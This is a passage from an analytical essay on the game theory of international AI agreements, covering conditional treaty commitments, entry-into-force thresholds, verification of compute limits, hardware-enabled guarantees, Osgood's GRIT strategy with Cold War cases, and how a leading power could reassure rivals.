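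Poorly worded conditional promises can contradict each other or leave the outcome open. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes two retailers who each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. If two players in a prisoner's dilemma each promise to match the other's action, however, they keep their promises whether they both pause or both race. Anthropic's statement of June 2026, that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so, has this second weakness, because every leading company could make the same statement and keep racing without breaking it.

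The solution is for each promise to depend on the other side's promise instead of its conduct. In another of Kalai and colleagues' examples, a divorcing couple hire lawyers. A flexible lawyer cooperates if the other side has also hired a flexible lawyer, and is aggressive otherwise. Hiring one is never worse than the alternatives, and if both spouses do so, they cooperate in what would otherwise be a prisoner's dilemma. For AI, a treaty could bind the United States to a compute cap if China had ratified the same text, and vice versa. Both caps would have to start on the same day, or one country would be making the first concession.

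### What conditional promises can achieve

Kalai and colleagues proved how far such promises can go in any game with two players and a finite number of actions. Their construction has five steps:

1. Each player submits a joint plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. The plan can name a single outcome, such as a mutual pause, or a lottery over several.
2. If the two plans are identical, the plan binds both players. For a lottery, they add their two numbers and use the part after the decimal point to draw the outcome. If one player picks its number at random, the other cannot bias the draw.
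3. If the plans differ, or if either player opts out, each takes its fallback action.
4. Each player chooses the fallback that keeps the other's payoff as low as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma this is racing, which leaves the other with at most −2.625.
5. A player that opts out or submits a different plan can therefore get no more than this minimum. If the agreed plan is worth at least as much, neither player gains by changing its submission.

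Any combination of payoffs that the game allows can therefore be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least its minimum. A mutual pause in the prisoner's dilemma qualifies, but so do many less equal plans. For example, one player could have a 27% chance of racing alone, with both pausing the rest of the time. That player would get about 1.2 on average and the other about −2.6, which is no worse than the other would get in a mutual race. The theorem shows that good agreements exist but does not determine which one the players will choose, so they may still hold out for better terms, as in Fearon's model. Kalai and colleagues think players who can communicate are fairly likely to sign the same contract.

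The theorem assumes that each side can see the other's commitment and that neither side can break its own. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their commitment devices are mathematical constructs that may not suit real situations. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) object that players may have to reveal their whole strategies to use such devices. They train software agents with a simpler procedure, in which each agent proposes its own next action, sees the other proposals and decides whether to commit. The proposals bind only if every agent commits. This procedure is enough to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. It resembles how states negotiate a treaty and then decide whether to ratify it.

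Governments also know things about their own programmes that their rivals do not. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the result to players with private information, but only for outcomes in which nobody gains by misrepresenting what they know. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* makes more outcomes possible by letting players promise to disclose their information on condition that others make suitable commitments.

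### Drawing lots in a game of chicken

A mediator can help even when the players cannot bind themselves. The mediator draws an outcome at random and privately tells each player what to do, and each is free to disobey. If neither gains by disobeying, game theorists call the arrangement a correlated equilibrium. With the chicken payoffs of the worked example, the best draw that treats both players equally is:

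| Outcome | Probability | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 26% | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first races | 37% | 4.5 | −9.75 |
| Only the second races | 37% | −9.75 | 4.5 |

A player told to race knows that the other has been told to pause, so it prefers to obey. A player told to pause does not know what the other will do, but it can work out from the probabilities in the table that the other has a 41% chance of pausing and a 59% chance of racing. Pausing and racing then have the same expected payoff, −5.75, so the player has no reason to disobey. If the mediator made a mutual pause any more likely, the player would prefer to race.

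With the mediator, each player gets −1.95 on average instead of −5.75, and the overall chance of disaster falls from 7.6% to 3.7%. A public coin toss to decide who races would give each player −2.625. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the players could toss the coin without a mediator by each sealing a 1 or a 2 in an envelope. The first player would race if the numbers matched, and the second if they did not. The mediator's draw is better than the toss because both players sometimes pause, but it works only if the instructions stay secret, because a player that knew the other was going to pause would race.

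A government might well refuse to take part in the lottery, because the draw would give it a 37% chance of having to let an adversary build the most powerful technology in the world unopposed. If it expected to win the contest anyway, even odds would look like a concession. It would also have to trust the mediator to draw fairly and keep both instructions secret. If the second racer added no danger, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and a player told to pause would ignore the instruction. A binding conditional pledge would give each side a payoff of 0 without these difficulties, so a lottery is worth considering only if the two sides cannot make such a pledge.

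### Treaties that wait for enough members

A treaty among many countries can be written to take effect only once enough of them have joined, so that a country can ratify early without giving anything up before the others do. The Montreal Protocol, which limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, had such a rule. Under UNEP's *Article 16*, it would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states or regional organisations, accounting for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of those chemicals, had ratified it by then. Otherwise, it would take effect 90 days after they met the conditions. Countries signed the protocol in September 1987, and enough ratified it in time, according to a note in the text published by Qanoon.

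No particular country had to join the Montreal Protocol for it to take effect. Only a country or bloc responsible for more than a third of consumption could have blocked it alone. But the countries that ratified it accepted that up to a third of consumption might remain outside the treaty.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is still not in force because it needs ratification by all 44 named countries that had nuclear weapons or the potential to build them. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reported that 179 countries were parties to the treaty, but nine of the 44 were not among them. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to put itself on the same footing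 as the United States, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

A long list of required members makes failure likely even if most are willing. If each of 44 countries independently had a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify would be about 10%, compared with about 90% for two countries.

Verification does not seem to be the main obstacle to the nuclear test ban treaty. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that oversees the treaty, said that its monitoring system could already detect even a relatively small nuclear explosion anywhere in the world, according to WTOP News' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). He wants China, Russia and the United States to ratify together. None of the three would then have to go first, but the treaty would still need ratification by the other six holdout states.

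States have largely stopped testing anyway. They carried out more than 2,000 tests before the treaty opened for signature and have carried out fewer than a dozen since. But each can easily start again. In late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of testing, which they deny, and said he had ordered American tests "on an equal basis". Russia's deputy foreign minister replied that Russia would resume testing only if the United States did so first. Each government made its conduct depend on the other's, but they had not agreed on terms or on what either was doing.

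An AI treaty could copy the Montreal rule by counting computing power instead of chemicals, but a two-thirds threshold would be too low. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' dataset, so it could bring the treaty into force with a few small countries, leaving China free to race. China has 15%, so its membership would be necessary only if the threshold were above 85%. It would be simpler to name both countries as required members. This would give each a veto, but the treaty could hardly work without either.

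### A treaty that pauses development when tests fail

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a "conditional AI safety treaty" that they say would need to include both the United States and China. "Conditional" refers to when work on a model must pause, rather than to this membership requirement. If government safety institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the countries would have to make sure that its developer paused work on it. Otherwise, development could continue.

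The treaty would apply to models trained with more than a threshold amount of computing, ideally including military ones. The safety institutes would set and revise this threshold, which earlier proposals put anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Public bodies with access to a model's inner workings would test it repeatedly during development, and accredited private auditors could review the developer's security and risk management. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing they used. Each country would enforce the rules on its own developers.

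Making a pause depend on test results could help governments that disagree about the danger reach an agreement. A government that put the risk at 1% would expect few pauses and so would lose little by signing, while one that put it at 15% would get the protection it wanted if it turned out to be right. But they would have to agree in advance on which results justified a pause. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make tests valid, reliable and comprehensive, and quote the UK's institute as saying that tests cannot certify a system as safe.

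A failed test would also stop only one model at a time. The leading developer would usually reach a dangerous capability first, so it would have to pause while its rivals caught up. They could not lawfully go further, because their models would then fail the same test. That limit protects the leader only if other countries' institutes are equally strict. The most sensitive tests may have to take place in the country that developed the model, so each government would depend on the other's institute for some results. In early 2025 China did not have an official national institute, although Scholefield and colleagues mention five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

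### How likely inspectors must be to catch a cheat

Once both sides have paused, each has to believe that secretly resuming would not pay. Let *d* be the chance that inspectors catch a cheat in time, which here means before it has gained a lead. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a player that cheats gets 4.5 if nobody notices and −2.625 if inspectors catch it, because its rival then races too. Keeping to the pause is worth 0, so cheating does not pay if

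4.5(1 − *d*) − 2.625*d* < 0

which is true when *d* is above 0.63. In general, *d* must exceed (T − R)/(T − P). The required chance depends heavily on how dangerous the potential cheat thinks racing is:

| Cheat's estimate of the risk | T | P | Required chance of being caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6.7 | −0.575 | 92% |
| 5% | 4.5 | −2.625 | 63% |
| 7% | 2.3 | −4.675 | 33% |
| 9% | 0.1 | −6.725 | 1% |

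Inspections have to be strict enough to deter the government least worried about the risk. If one government puts the risk at 7% and the other at 3%, inspections with a 50% chance of catching a violation will deter the first but not the second. Convincing the second government of the danger would help the treaty as much as a large improvement in inspections.

How often inspectors need to look depends on how long a cheating side needs to get ahead. In Gan's model, this time shrinks during a pause as both sides add chips. For a laggard whose own research is as fast as the leader's, it falls from 4.4 months at the start of the pause to 1.2 months after two years. To have a 63% chance of catching the laggard before it gets ahead, inspectors would need a 20% chance of detecting the cheating each month at the start and a 56% chance two years later. A pause that didn't limit chip production would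 therefore need steadily better inspections to last.

Six independent inspection methods that each had a 16% chance of exposing a cheat would together expose it about 65% of the time. In practice, a single trick, such as hiding a data centre, might defeat several of them at once. If an honest country had a 10% chance of a false accusation that ended the pause, the pause would be worth less, and the required chance of exposing a cheat would rise from 63% to 67%. Better inspection usually helps, although in Fudenberg and Koh's model faster detection can backfire when trust is very low.

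### What inspectors can check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into two parts. Inspectors have to confirm that declared chips did what their owners reported, and they have to make sure that nobody is using large numbers of undeclared chips. The study covers projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. The methods differ in how much preparation they need:

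| What inspectors check | Methods that need little new technology | Methods that need more work |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Customs records, financial data, reports of sales | Built-in identifiers that let inspectors track each chip |
| Data centres | Satellite and infrared images, electricity use, site visits, spying | Ways to rule out hidden sites or many small ones |
| Training runs | Whistleblowers, staff interviews, spying | Secure chip features, network monitors, power sensors in data centres |

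Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial information the most feasible source, followed by remote sensing, inspections and monitoring through hardware. The easiest methods reveal the least about what a data centre is computing. Satellites and electricity records might show that a site had shut down. But many data centres would stay busy serving customers during a pause in training, and it would be hard to tell from outside whether they were also training a new model.

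Insiders could report violations of an agreement. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A government could limit how many people know, or threaten those who do. Chip features and external monitors could provide stronger evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that violators could probably get around them until researchers make substantial progress.

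In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded that countries could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. Rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even after five years.

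The scheme they describe would let a country prove that it had followed the rules without handing over its models:

1. As a data centre runs, its hardware produces short codes that identify the data and programs it is using without revealing them.
2. The country later sends the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the codes, so the country cannot substitute something harmless.
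4. They run the agreed tests and release only the results.

The inspecting country never sees the model, and the inspected country never sees the details of the tests, which it could otherwise use to train the model to pass. Some leading chips already have "confidential computing" features that could produce the codes. Alternatively, engineers could install new devices in the networks that connect the chips. Harack and colleagues think that developing these devices might take as little as several months, whereas adding new features to chips would take years, but they say the cost and difficulty of using the devices on a large scale are still unknown.

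Part of this already works. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected one another's code and ran it on private data without revealing the data. He thinks companies could now use this approach at scale for commercial models. But the chip features it relies on were not designed to resist a determined attack by the United States or China, so he would not trust them with state secrets.

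### Treaties that rely on special hardware

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider attaching a secure processor to every powerful AI chip. The processor could prove what the chip had done or block computations that a treaty prohibited. They use a simple game to work out when two countries would keep such a treaty.

Keeping the treaty is worth 1 to each country. A country that breaks it starts a race, which ends in a catastrophe with probability P(doom). If there is no catastrophe, the first country to break the treaty wins with probability P(W|D) and gets U(W). Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Neither country gains by breaking the treaty if

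U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

If the value of winning, U(W), is 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe, P(doom), is 10%, a country gains from breaking the treaty only if its chance of winning is above 74%. If U(W) is 2, the threshold falls to 56%. When P(doom) is above 1 − 1/U(W), which is 33% for a U(W) of 1.5, a country would not gain from breaking the treaty even if it were certain to win. (The paper prints this limit as 1/U(W), which does not follow from its inequality unless U(W) is 2.)

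Aarne and Petrie admit that a country would probably rather lose to another country than suffer a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the threshold in their main example would fall from 74% to 61%. The prisoner's dilemma in the worked example has a similar threshold of 68%. A player that cheats with a 63% chance of being caught in time also has a 68% chance of winning, because it is sure to win if it isn't caught in time and has even odds if it is.

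The model also shows why a leader might refuse to join. If winning were worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe were 10%, a country with an 80% chance of winning would get 1.08 by staying out. It would prefer the treaty if the chance of catastrophe were above about 17%, or if the laggard offered enough compensation.

Aarne and Petrie compare processors that only report violations with processors that prevent them. If the processors only report violations, a country can respond quickly when its rival cheats, which keeps the cheater's chance of winning close to one half. But both countries still have unrestricted chips, so the treaty's collapse could set off a very fast race. Processors that block prohibited computations make the treaty harder to break. However, a country that found a way around the block could race while its rival's chips were still restricted, and a software flaw might unlock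 many of its chips at once.

Both kinds of treaty depend on trustworthy hardware. Inspectors could take one in every 1,000 finished devices and test it thoroughly. They would have a 63% chance of finding at least one tampered device if 1,000 had been tampered with, and an 86% chance if 2,000 had. Those odds might deter a country from secretly assembling a large cluster. But stealing a powerful model from the system could take only one tampered device, which such a small sample would almost certainly miss.

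### When inspection reveals too much

A country could dispel the fear that it will cheat on an arms control agreement by giving inspectors enough access, so that fear cannot fully explain why such agreements are rare. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that countries often refuse because the same access would help an enemy defeat them. An agreement has to reveal enough to deter cheating but not so much that the inspecting side would rather attack or resume the arms race, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

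The worked example also illustrates the second limit. Suppose that what a country learns from inspections raises its chance of winning a mutual race from 50% to *w*. With a 5% risk of disaster, openly abandoning the pause is then worth 14.25*w* − 9.75, which is positive when *w* is above 68%. A country that learned this much would break the treaty even if its rival started racing again on the same day. If both sides learned equally useful things, the advantages might cancel out, but a leader would usually have more to reveal.

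In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspection reveals nothing useful except whether a country is complying, a deal is always possible, however tempting it would be to cheat. Inspectors can then look closely enough to catch any violation at once, and the inspected country loses nothing by letting them. That is why inspection methods that release only a test result are worth investing in.

Without such methods, a country may obstruct inspections even when it is not cheating. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use them to help overthrow him. The inspections therefore never convinced Washington that Iraq had disarmed, which contributed to the war of 2003. Governments that took the obstruction as proof of cheating were wrong, and they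 could make the same mistake about a country that refused to open its AI laboratories.

Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on inspections because it feared German rearmament. The most successful agreements of the period limited large warships, which spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union also mostly limited weapons they could monitor from outside. They accepted inspections only in rare cases where they thought the risk to their security was low, as in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

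Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict to be worst when the restricted activity is small, quick or similar to civilian work, and when it takes place near other secrets. They contrast the production of nuclear material, which needs a few large plants, with its assembly into weapons, which could happen at many military bases. AI has features of both. A large data centre is easy to spot, but its computations may look much like ordinary commercial work, and an inspector could obtain the model itself by copying one file.

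Some of these difficulties depend on where governments put their AI chips. An AI cluster inside a weapons laboratory would be much harder to open to inspectors than one on a commercial site. Harack and colleagues therefore advise governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment now, before they agree on any inspections.

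## Unilateral first steps, signals and payments

A government can make a concession without a treaty, an inspector or a mediator. If it makes a small one and its rival reciprocates, both can go further, and if the rival does nothing, the government has lost little. But a concession small enough to be safe may not convince anyone.

### Osgood's plan

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that the United States use small concessions to wind down the Cold War. He thought that each side was waiting for the other to give way, while its own threats provoked equal threats in reply. He called his remedy GRIT, for graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, and described it as "an arms race in reverse". The magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes his six rules, which amount to the following:

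- Start with small risks, and take larger ones only as the opponent reciprocates.
- Spread the steps across different regions and fields, such as science, trade and law as well as weapons.
- Do not let the opponent predict where or when the next step will come.
- Be sincere, because allies and enemies would soon see through a trick.
- Announce each step before taking it, as part of a deliberate policy, and invite a reply.
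- Keep going for a considerable time, even if the opponent does not respond at first.

*Arms Control without Treaties* (Bunn and Holloway, 1998) compares GRIT with two other strategies. A government using GRIT might take 50 warheads off its missiles, announce plans to remove more, and invite its rival to do something similar. Under tit-for-tat, it would remove 50 and wait for an equivalent response before removing any others. Under conditional reciprocity, it would offer to remove 100 if its rival did the same. GRIT gives a suspicious rival time to change its mind, but it also means making several concessions to a hostile one without getting anything back. Osgood seems to have come to share this worry. Sarah Bidgood, a nonproliferation researcher, notes that his revised list of ten criteria, from 1980, put much more emphasis on protecting a country whose rival took advantage of it.

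### How large the first step should be

According to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), Osgood wanted each step to be small and reversible enough not to endanger the United States, yet large enough to convince the Soviet Union of a real change. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) examined when one step can do both and concluded that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation.

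Kydd's model has two rounds. The players first decide whether to cooperate on something minor. Each then sees what the other did, and they decide whether to cooperate on something important. A trustworthy player has the payoffs of an assurance game, and an untrustworthy one has those of a prisoner's dilemma. Neither knows which type the other is. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, use these payoffs for the second round:

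| Player's type | Both cooperate | Defects alone | Both defect | Cooperates alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Untrustworthy | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The first-round payoffs are the same numbers multiplied by *f*, the size of the first step relative to what is at stake later. Suppose each player thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is trustworthy, and both expect only trustworthy players to cooperate in the first round. A player that cooperates will then have the trust of a trustworthy partner in the second round, while one that defects will not. Over the two rounds, the average payoffs are:

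| Size of first step (*f*) | Trustworthy player cooperates / defects | Untrustworthy player cooperates / defects | Who takes the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.28 / 0.06 | 0.22 / 0.12 | Both types |
| 50% | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.20 | Only the trustworthy |
| 80% | 0.08 / 0.16 | −0.08 / 0.32 | Neither type |

A step of 30% is not convincing, because an untrustworthy player would gladly take it in order to exploit its partner later. A step of 80% is too risky even for a trustworthy player. At 50%, the first round reveals who is trustworthy. If *t* is the chance that the other player is trustworthy, the two types separate when

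2*t* < *f* < 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*)

At 20% trust, the step has to be worth between 40% and 67% of the later stakes. The range is 20% to 25% at 10% trust, and 10% to 11% at 5% trust. Once trust reaches 50%, there is no upper limit. Some step always works, but the less the players trust each other, the smaller it has to be and the more precisely they have to judge it.

The payoffs in the worked example leave more room for error. Suppose a trustworthy government puts the risk of disaster at 15%, whether one side races or both do, and would therefore pause if its rival did. An untrustworthy government, which need not be malicious, puts the risk at 5% and would race against a paused rival. At 10% trust, a step worth between about 10% and 25% of a full pause would distinguish the two.

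In Kydd's model both players move at the same time, whereas in Osgood's plan the opponent sees a step before answering it. The opponent doesn't risk cooperating alone, so its answer is weaker evidence of good faith. With the payoffs above, an untrustworthy opponent gets 2*f* by ignoring the step. If answering is enough to win the other side's trust, the opponent gets *f* + 2 by answering and then cheating in the second round, so it would answer any step worth less than twice the later stakes. The political scientist Nicholas Wheeler, whom Bidgood cites, similarly objects that under GRIT the temptation to cheat grows with each round, and that nothing in the plan ensures that a partner who was reliable on small matters will be reliable on large ones.

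Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model by having 321 people, almost all undergraduates, play it as a game for money. As the model predicts, pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most often in the second round when the first step was medium-sized. Cooperating on a larger first step was also better evidence that a player was trustworthy. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves when the first step was worth 20% of the later stakes, but nearly 85% when it was worth twice the later stakes.

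But the players cooperated much less than the model predicts. When the chance of facing a trustworthy partner was one in three, 60% to 80% of trustworthy pairs ended in conflict even after a medium-sized step. Kydd had argued that cooperation is possible even when trust is low, if the first step is small enough. The players were students playing for a dollar, but they knew the exact odds and payoffs, which governments do not.

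### Four steps and their answers

Four Cold War concessions show how differently a rival can respond:

| First step | What the first country gave up | Rival's answer | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, June 1963 | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, while others also held back | Paused its own tests, then agreed to a treaty | Days for the first replies, six weeks for the treaty |
| Nixon, November 1969 | All offensive biological weapons | Signed a ban, then secretly expanded its own programme | More than two years |
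| Gorbachev, August 1985 | All nuclear tests, for a limited period that he later extended | Kept testing | None in 18 months |
| Bush, September 1991 | Ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, and the deployment of such weapons at sea | Announced similar withdrawals | Eight days |

In a speech on 10 June 1963, President Kennedy said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so", according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. The country had not carried out such a test since the previous November, so the promise required it to give up little. The Soviet Union paused its testing without announcing it, according to Russia Matters. Clinton St. Quarterly reports that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered production of strategic bombers to stop five days after the speech, and that the two sides agreed on a hotline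 within ten days. On 25 July, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech*. The treaty still allowed underground tests.

It is unclear whether Kennedy was following Osgood. The Belfer Center article says Kennedy knew Osgood's book, and Bidgood found it listed among Kennedy's papers. But Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said that he had not heard of GRIT until many years later and that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech.

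By the autumn the exchange of concessions had slowed. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly, thought the exchange had succeeded too well. The Soviet Union began to offer steps of its own, and Washington had to respond or spoil the new mood. West Germany was also objecting, and an election was approaching. Some reciprocal steps continued under President Johnson, according to the Belfer Center article.

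President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was a much larger concession, and it was unconditional. The United States destroyed its stockpile and limited itself to defensive research. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, which had no system of inspections, and went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and assumed that the Americans were hiding their work too. A country can therefore keep its word and still fail to reassure a rival that has no way to check.

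Mikhail Gorbachev's test moratorium was easy to check and followed Osgood's advice closely. He announced it in advance, invited the United States to join, and extended it several times although the Americans kept testing. The Reagan administration refused to join because it wanted to keep developing and checking its own weapons, and it objected that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and that a ban would be hard to verify. Soviet tests resumed in February 1987. The moratorium did let American scientists set up monitoring stations near the main Soviet test site, which made later limits on testing easier to verify. *Gorbachev and GRIT*, a paper from RAND, examines whether arms control in those years succeeded because of unilateral steps or in spite of them.

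President George H. W. Bush's step in September 1991 drew the fastest formal response of the four. A failed coup in Moscow the month before had raised fears about who controlled thousands of small, scattered Soviet weapons. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its own, and Gorbachev followed eight days later. A treaty could have taken years, and the Soviet Union dissolved within three months. But neither side inspected the other's withdrawals, and American officials later doubted that Russia had kept all its promises.

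Both steps that the other side answered in good faith followed private contact. Kennedy's team had consulted the Soviets informally before his speech, and talks on a test ban were already due to begin. Bush told Gorbachev of his plan shortly before announcing it. Bunn and Holloway likewise find that in most cases where a unilateral step led to cooperation, the two sides had discussed it beforehand. The Soviets could also match both Kennedy's and Bush's steps easily and had their own reasons to want the result. In 1985, by contrast, the United States seems to have preferred mutual testing to a mutual halt, a deadlock that a gesture of good faith could not resolve.

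Four cases are weak evidence, partly because historians remember gestures that mattered and may forget those that nobody noticed. Other causes also contributed, since the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments in 1962 and the Soviet Union was collapsing by 1991. Kennedy and Bush also gave up things their countries could easily spare, so their success is little evidence of how a larger sacrifice, such as a pause in AI development, would turn out. Rivals could detect a nuclear test in the atmosphere from thousands of miles away. A pause in training is harder to confirm from outside, and in this respect AI is closer to biological weapons. Anthropic's decision to admit outside evaluators, which OpenAI matched within hours, was a small step of the kind Osgood recommended, but neither company has yet followed it with a joint limit.

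### Reassuring a rival before winning

A country close to a decisive lead in AI has to reassure its rival about what it will do after it wins. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could convince other states that it would not use such a lead to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling". This reassurance is meant to remove the motive for a preventive attack. It would not be a first concession, because the United States would continue to develop AI. But it might make a limit easier to agree on, because in Roussel and colleagues' model a laggard is more willing to pause when the winner's advantage is smaller.

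Patell and Guest's game has three steps:

1. The leader knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, and chooses a signal.
2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. A war costs each side *c*.
3. If there is no attack, the leader gains a decisive advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Exploiting it is worth *V*<sub>D</sub> to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. It costs the rival *V*<sub>B</sub>, which is more than the cost of war.

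To see how the signals differ, suppose that each side loses 10 in a war, and an aggressive leader gains 40 from exploiting its rival, which loses 50.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilizing troops | An aggressive leader copies it |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad | An aggressive leader copies it |
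| Tied hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public vow | Works if breaking the vow costs at least 40 |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Assets held by a third party | Works if the assets are worth at least 40 |

A restrained leader would pay up to 10 to prevent an attack. An aggressive one would pay up to 50, because it would avoid the same war and also gain 40 by exploiting its advantage. An aggressive leader will therefore pay any sunk cost that a restrained one would. The same is true of instalment costs. In Kydd's model, a step could expose an untrustworthy player because taking it meant giving up an immediate gain. Here the whole prize comes at the end, so an aggressive leader has a strong reason to wait.

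Tied hands and reducible costs can work by changing what an aggressive leader would do. If the penalty for breaking its promise exceeds 40, it will keep the promise, and the rival no longer needs to know which type it faces. But Patell and Guest doubt that breaking a public promise could bring a penalty that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries would have little leverage over a state that no longer needed their cooperation.

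A leader's intentions can also change between the promise and the victory. In the game, a rival that expects a restrained leader to turn aggressive with probability *p* will refrain from attacking only if *p* is below *c*/*V*<sub>B</sub>, or 20% with these numbers. Even a sincere promise from an American president could fail to meet this condition, because the rival also has to consider the next president.

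Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. This arrangement could last indefinitely, whereas a deposit returned on a fixed date would protect the United States' rival only until then. But if AI made the United States enormously rich, the value of the chips might be trivial to it, and it might be able to take them back by force.

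### Guarantees that remove the option

A more ambitious approach would make trampling impossible. Developers could build AI systems that lacked the most threatening abilities, or that refused to help with an attack even if the government asked. Patell and Guest raise four difficulties. Developers cannot yet make models refuse such requests reliably. A rival would have to verify the known systems and confirm that there were no secret ones. A harmless-looking system could help to invent a weapon that worked without it. The guarantee would also have to cover every later system that the original systems helped to build.

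They also discuss weapons that could fire only in response to an attack, and switches that would cut power to important military data centres if the United States struck first. Such devices would have to be hard for either side to fool. The United States might fake evidence of an attack so that its weapons would fire, while an enemy might fake evidence of an American strike to shut down American data centres. Limiting where a weapon can operate would be easier, because the device would only have to establish its location, not who started a war.

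Some of their other proposals could start sooner. The government could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave, or require the president to consult Congress before a first strike. A consultation law might miss AI-enabled attacks if it were worded like a bill introduced in 2014, which covered combat operations of more than a week by members of the armed forces. An AI-enabled attack might be over sooner and involve no soldiers. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm a rival that took them as a sign the weapons were coming.

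Modest measures may be enough to prevent an attack if the rival is unsure whether the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose the rival sees a 60% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States will get it if it is, and a 60% chance that the United States would then exploit it. The chance of trampling is then about 22%, just above the 20% at which the rival attacks in the example. If reassurance lowered the chance of exploitation to 50%, the chance of trampling would fall to 18% and the rival would hold back. If the rival were certain that the United States would gain the advantage, the same reassurance would leave the chance of trampling at 50%, and the rival would still attack.

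### Sharing technology to keep a laggard out

A leader can also offer its rival something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* models two states that decide in each period whether to do AI research. Research costs money and can cause an accident that harms both states, but it sometimes produces a discovery, which is immediately useful. Any discovery might also be the breakthrough that wins the race, but nobody knows in advance which one will be.

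The states can avoid a race with the following deal:

1. The laggard stops its research.
2. The leader continues. Each time it makes a discovery, it shares an older one with the laggard.
3. The gap between them therefore stays the same until the leader makes the final breakthrough, which it keeps.
4. If the laggard resumes research or the leader stops sharing, the deal ends permanently and each side goes back to pursuing its own interests, usually by racing.

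The laggard gets a steady supply of technology without paying for research, and the leader is sure to win. Both are also safer, because only one is trying out new technology. But only the laggard pauses, so the deal does nothing about the danger from the leader's research.

Whether both sides accept the deal can depend on how far behind the laggard is. In one example, research produces a discovery 40% of the time, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. Winning is worth 1 per period and losing is worth −4. If the laggard is one discovery behind, it refuses the deal because it has a good chance of overtaking. If it is two behind, both sides accept. If it is three or more behind, the leader refuses because it is so likely to win that sharing isn't worthwhile.

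Higher stakes can make this deal easier to reach. In the same example, if the harm from losing is 1 instead of 4, the leader will refuse the deal whatever the gap, although the laggard will always accept it. The leader shares because it fears losing, and a harm of 1 is too small to make sharing worthwhile.

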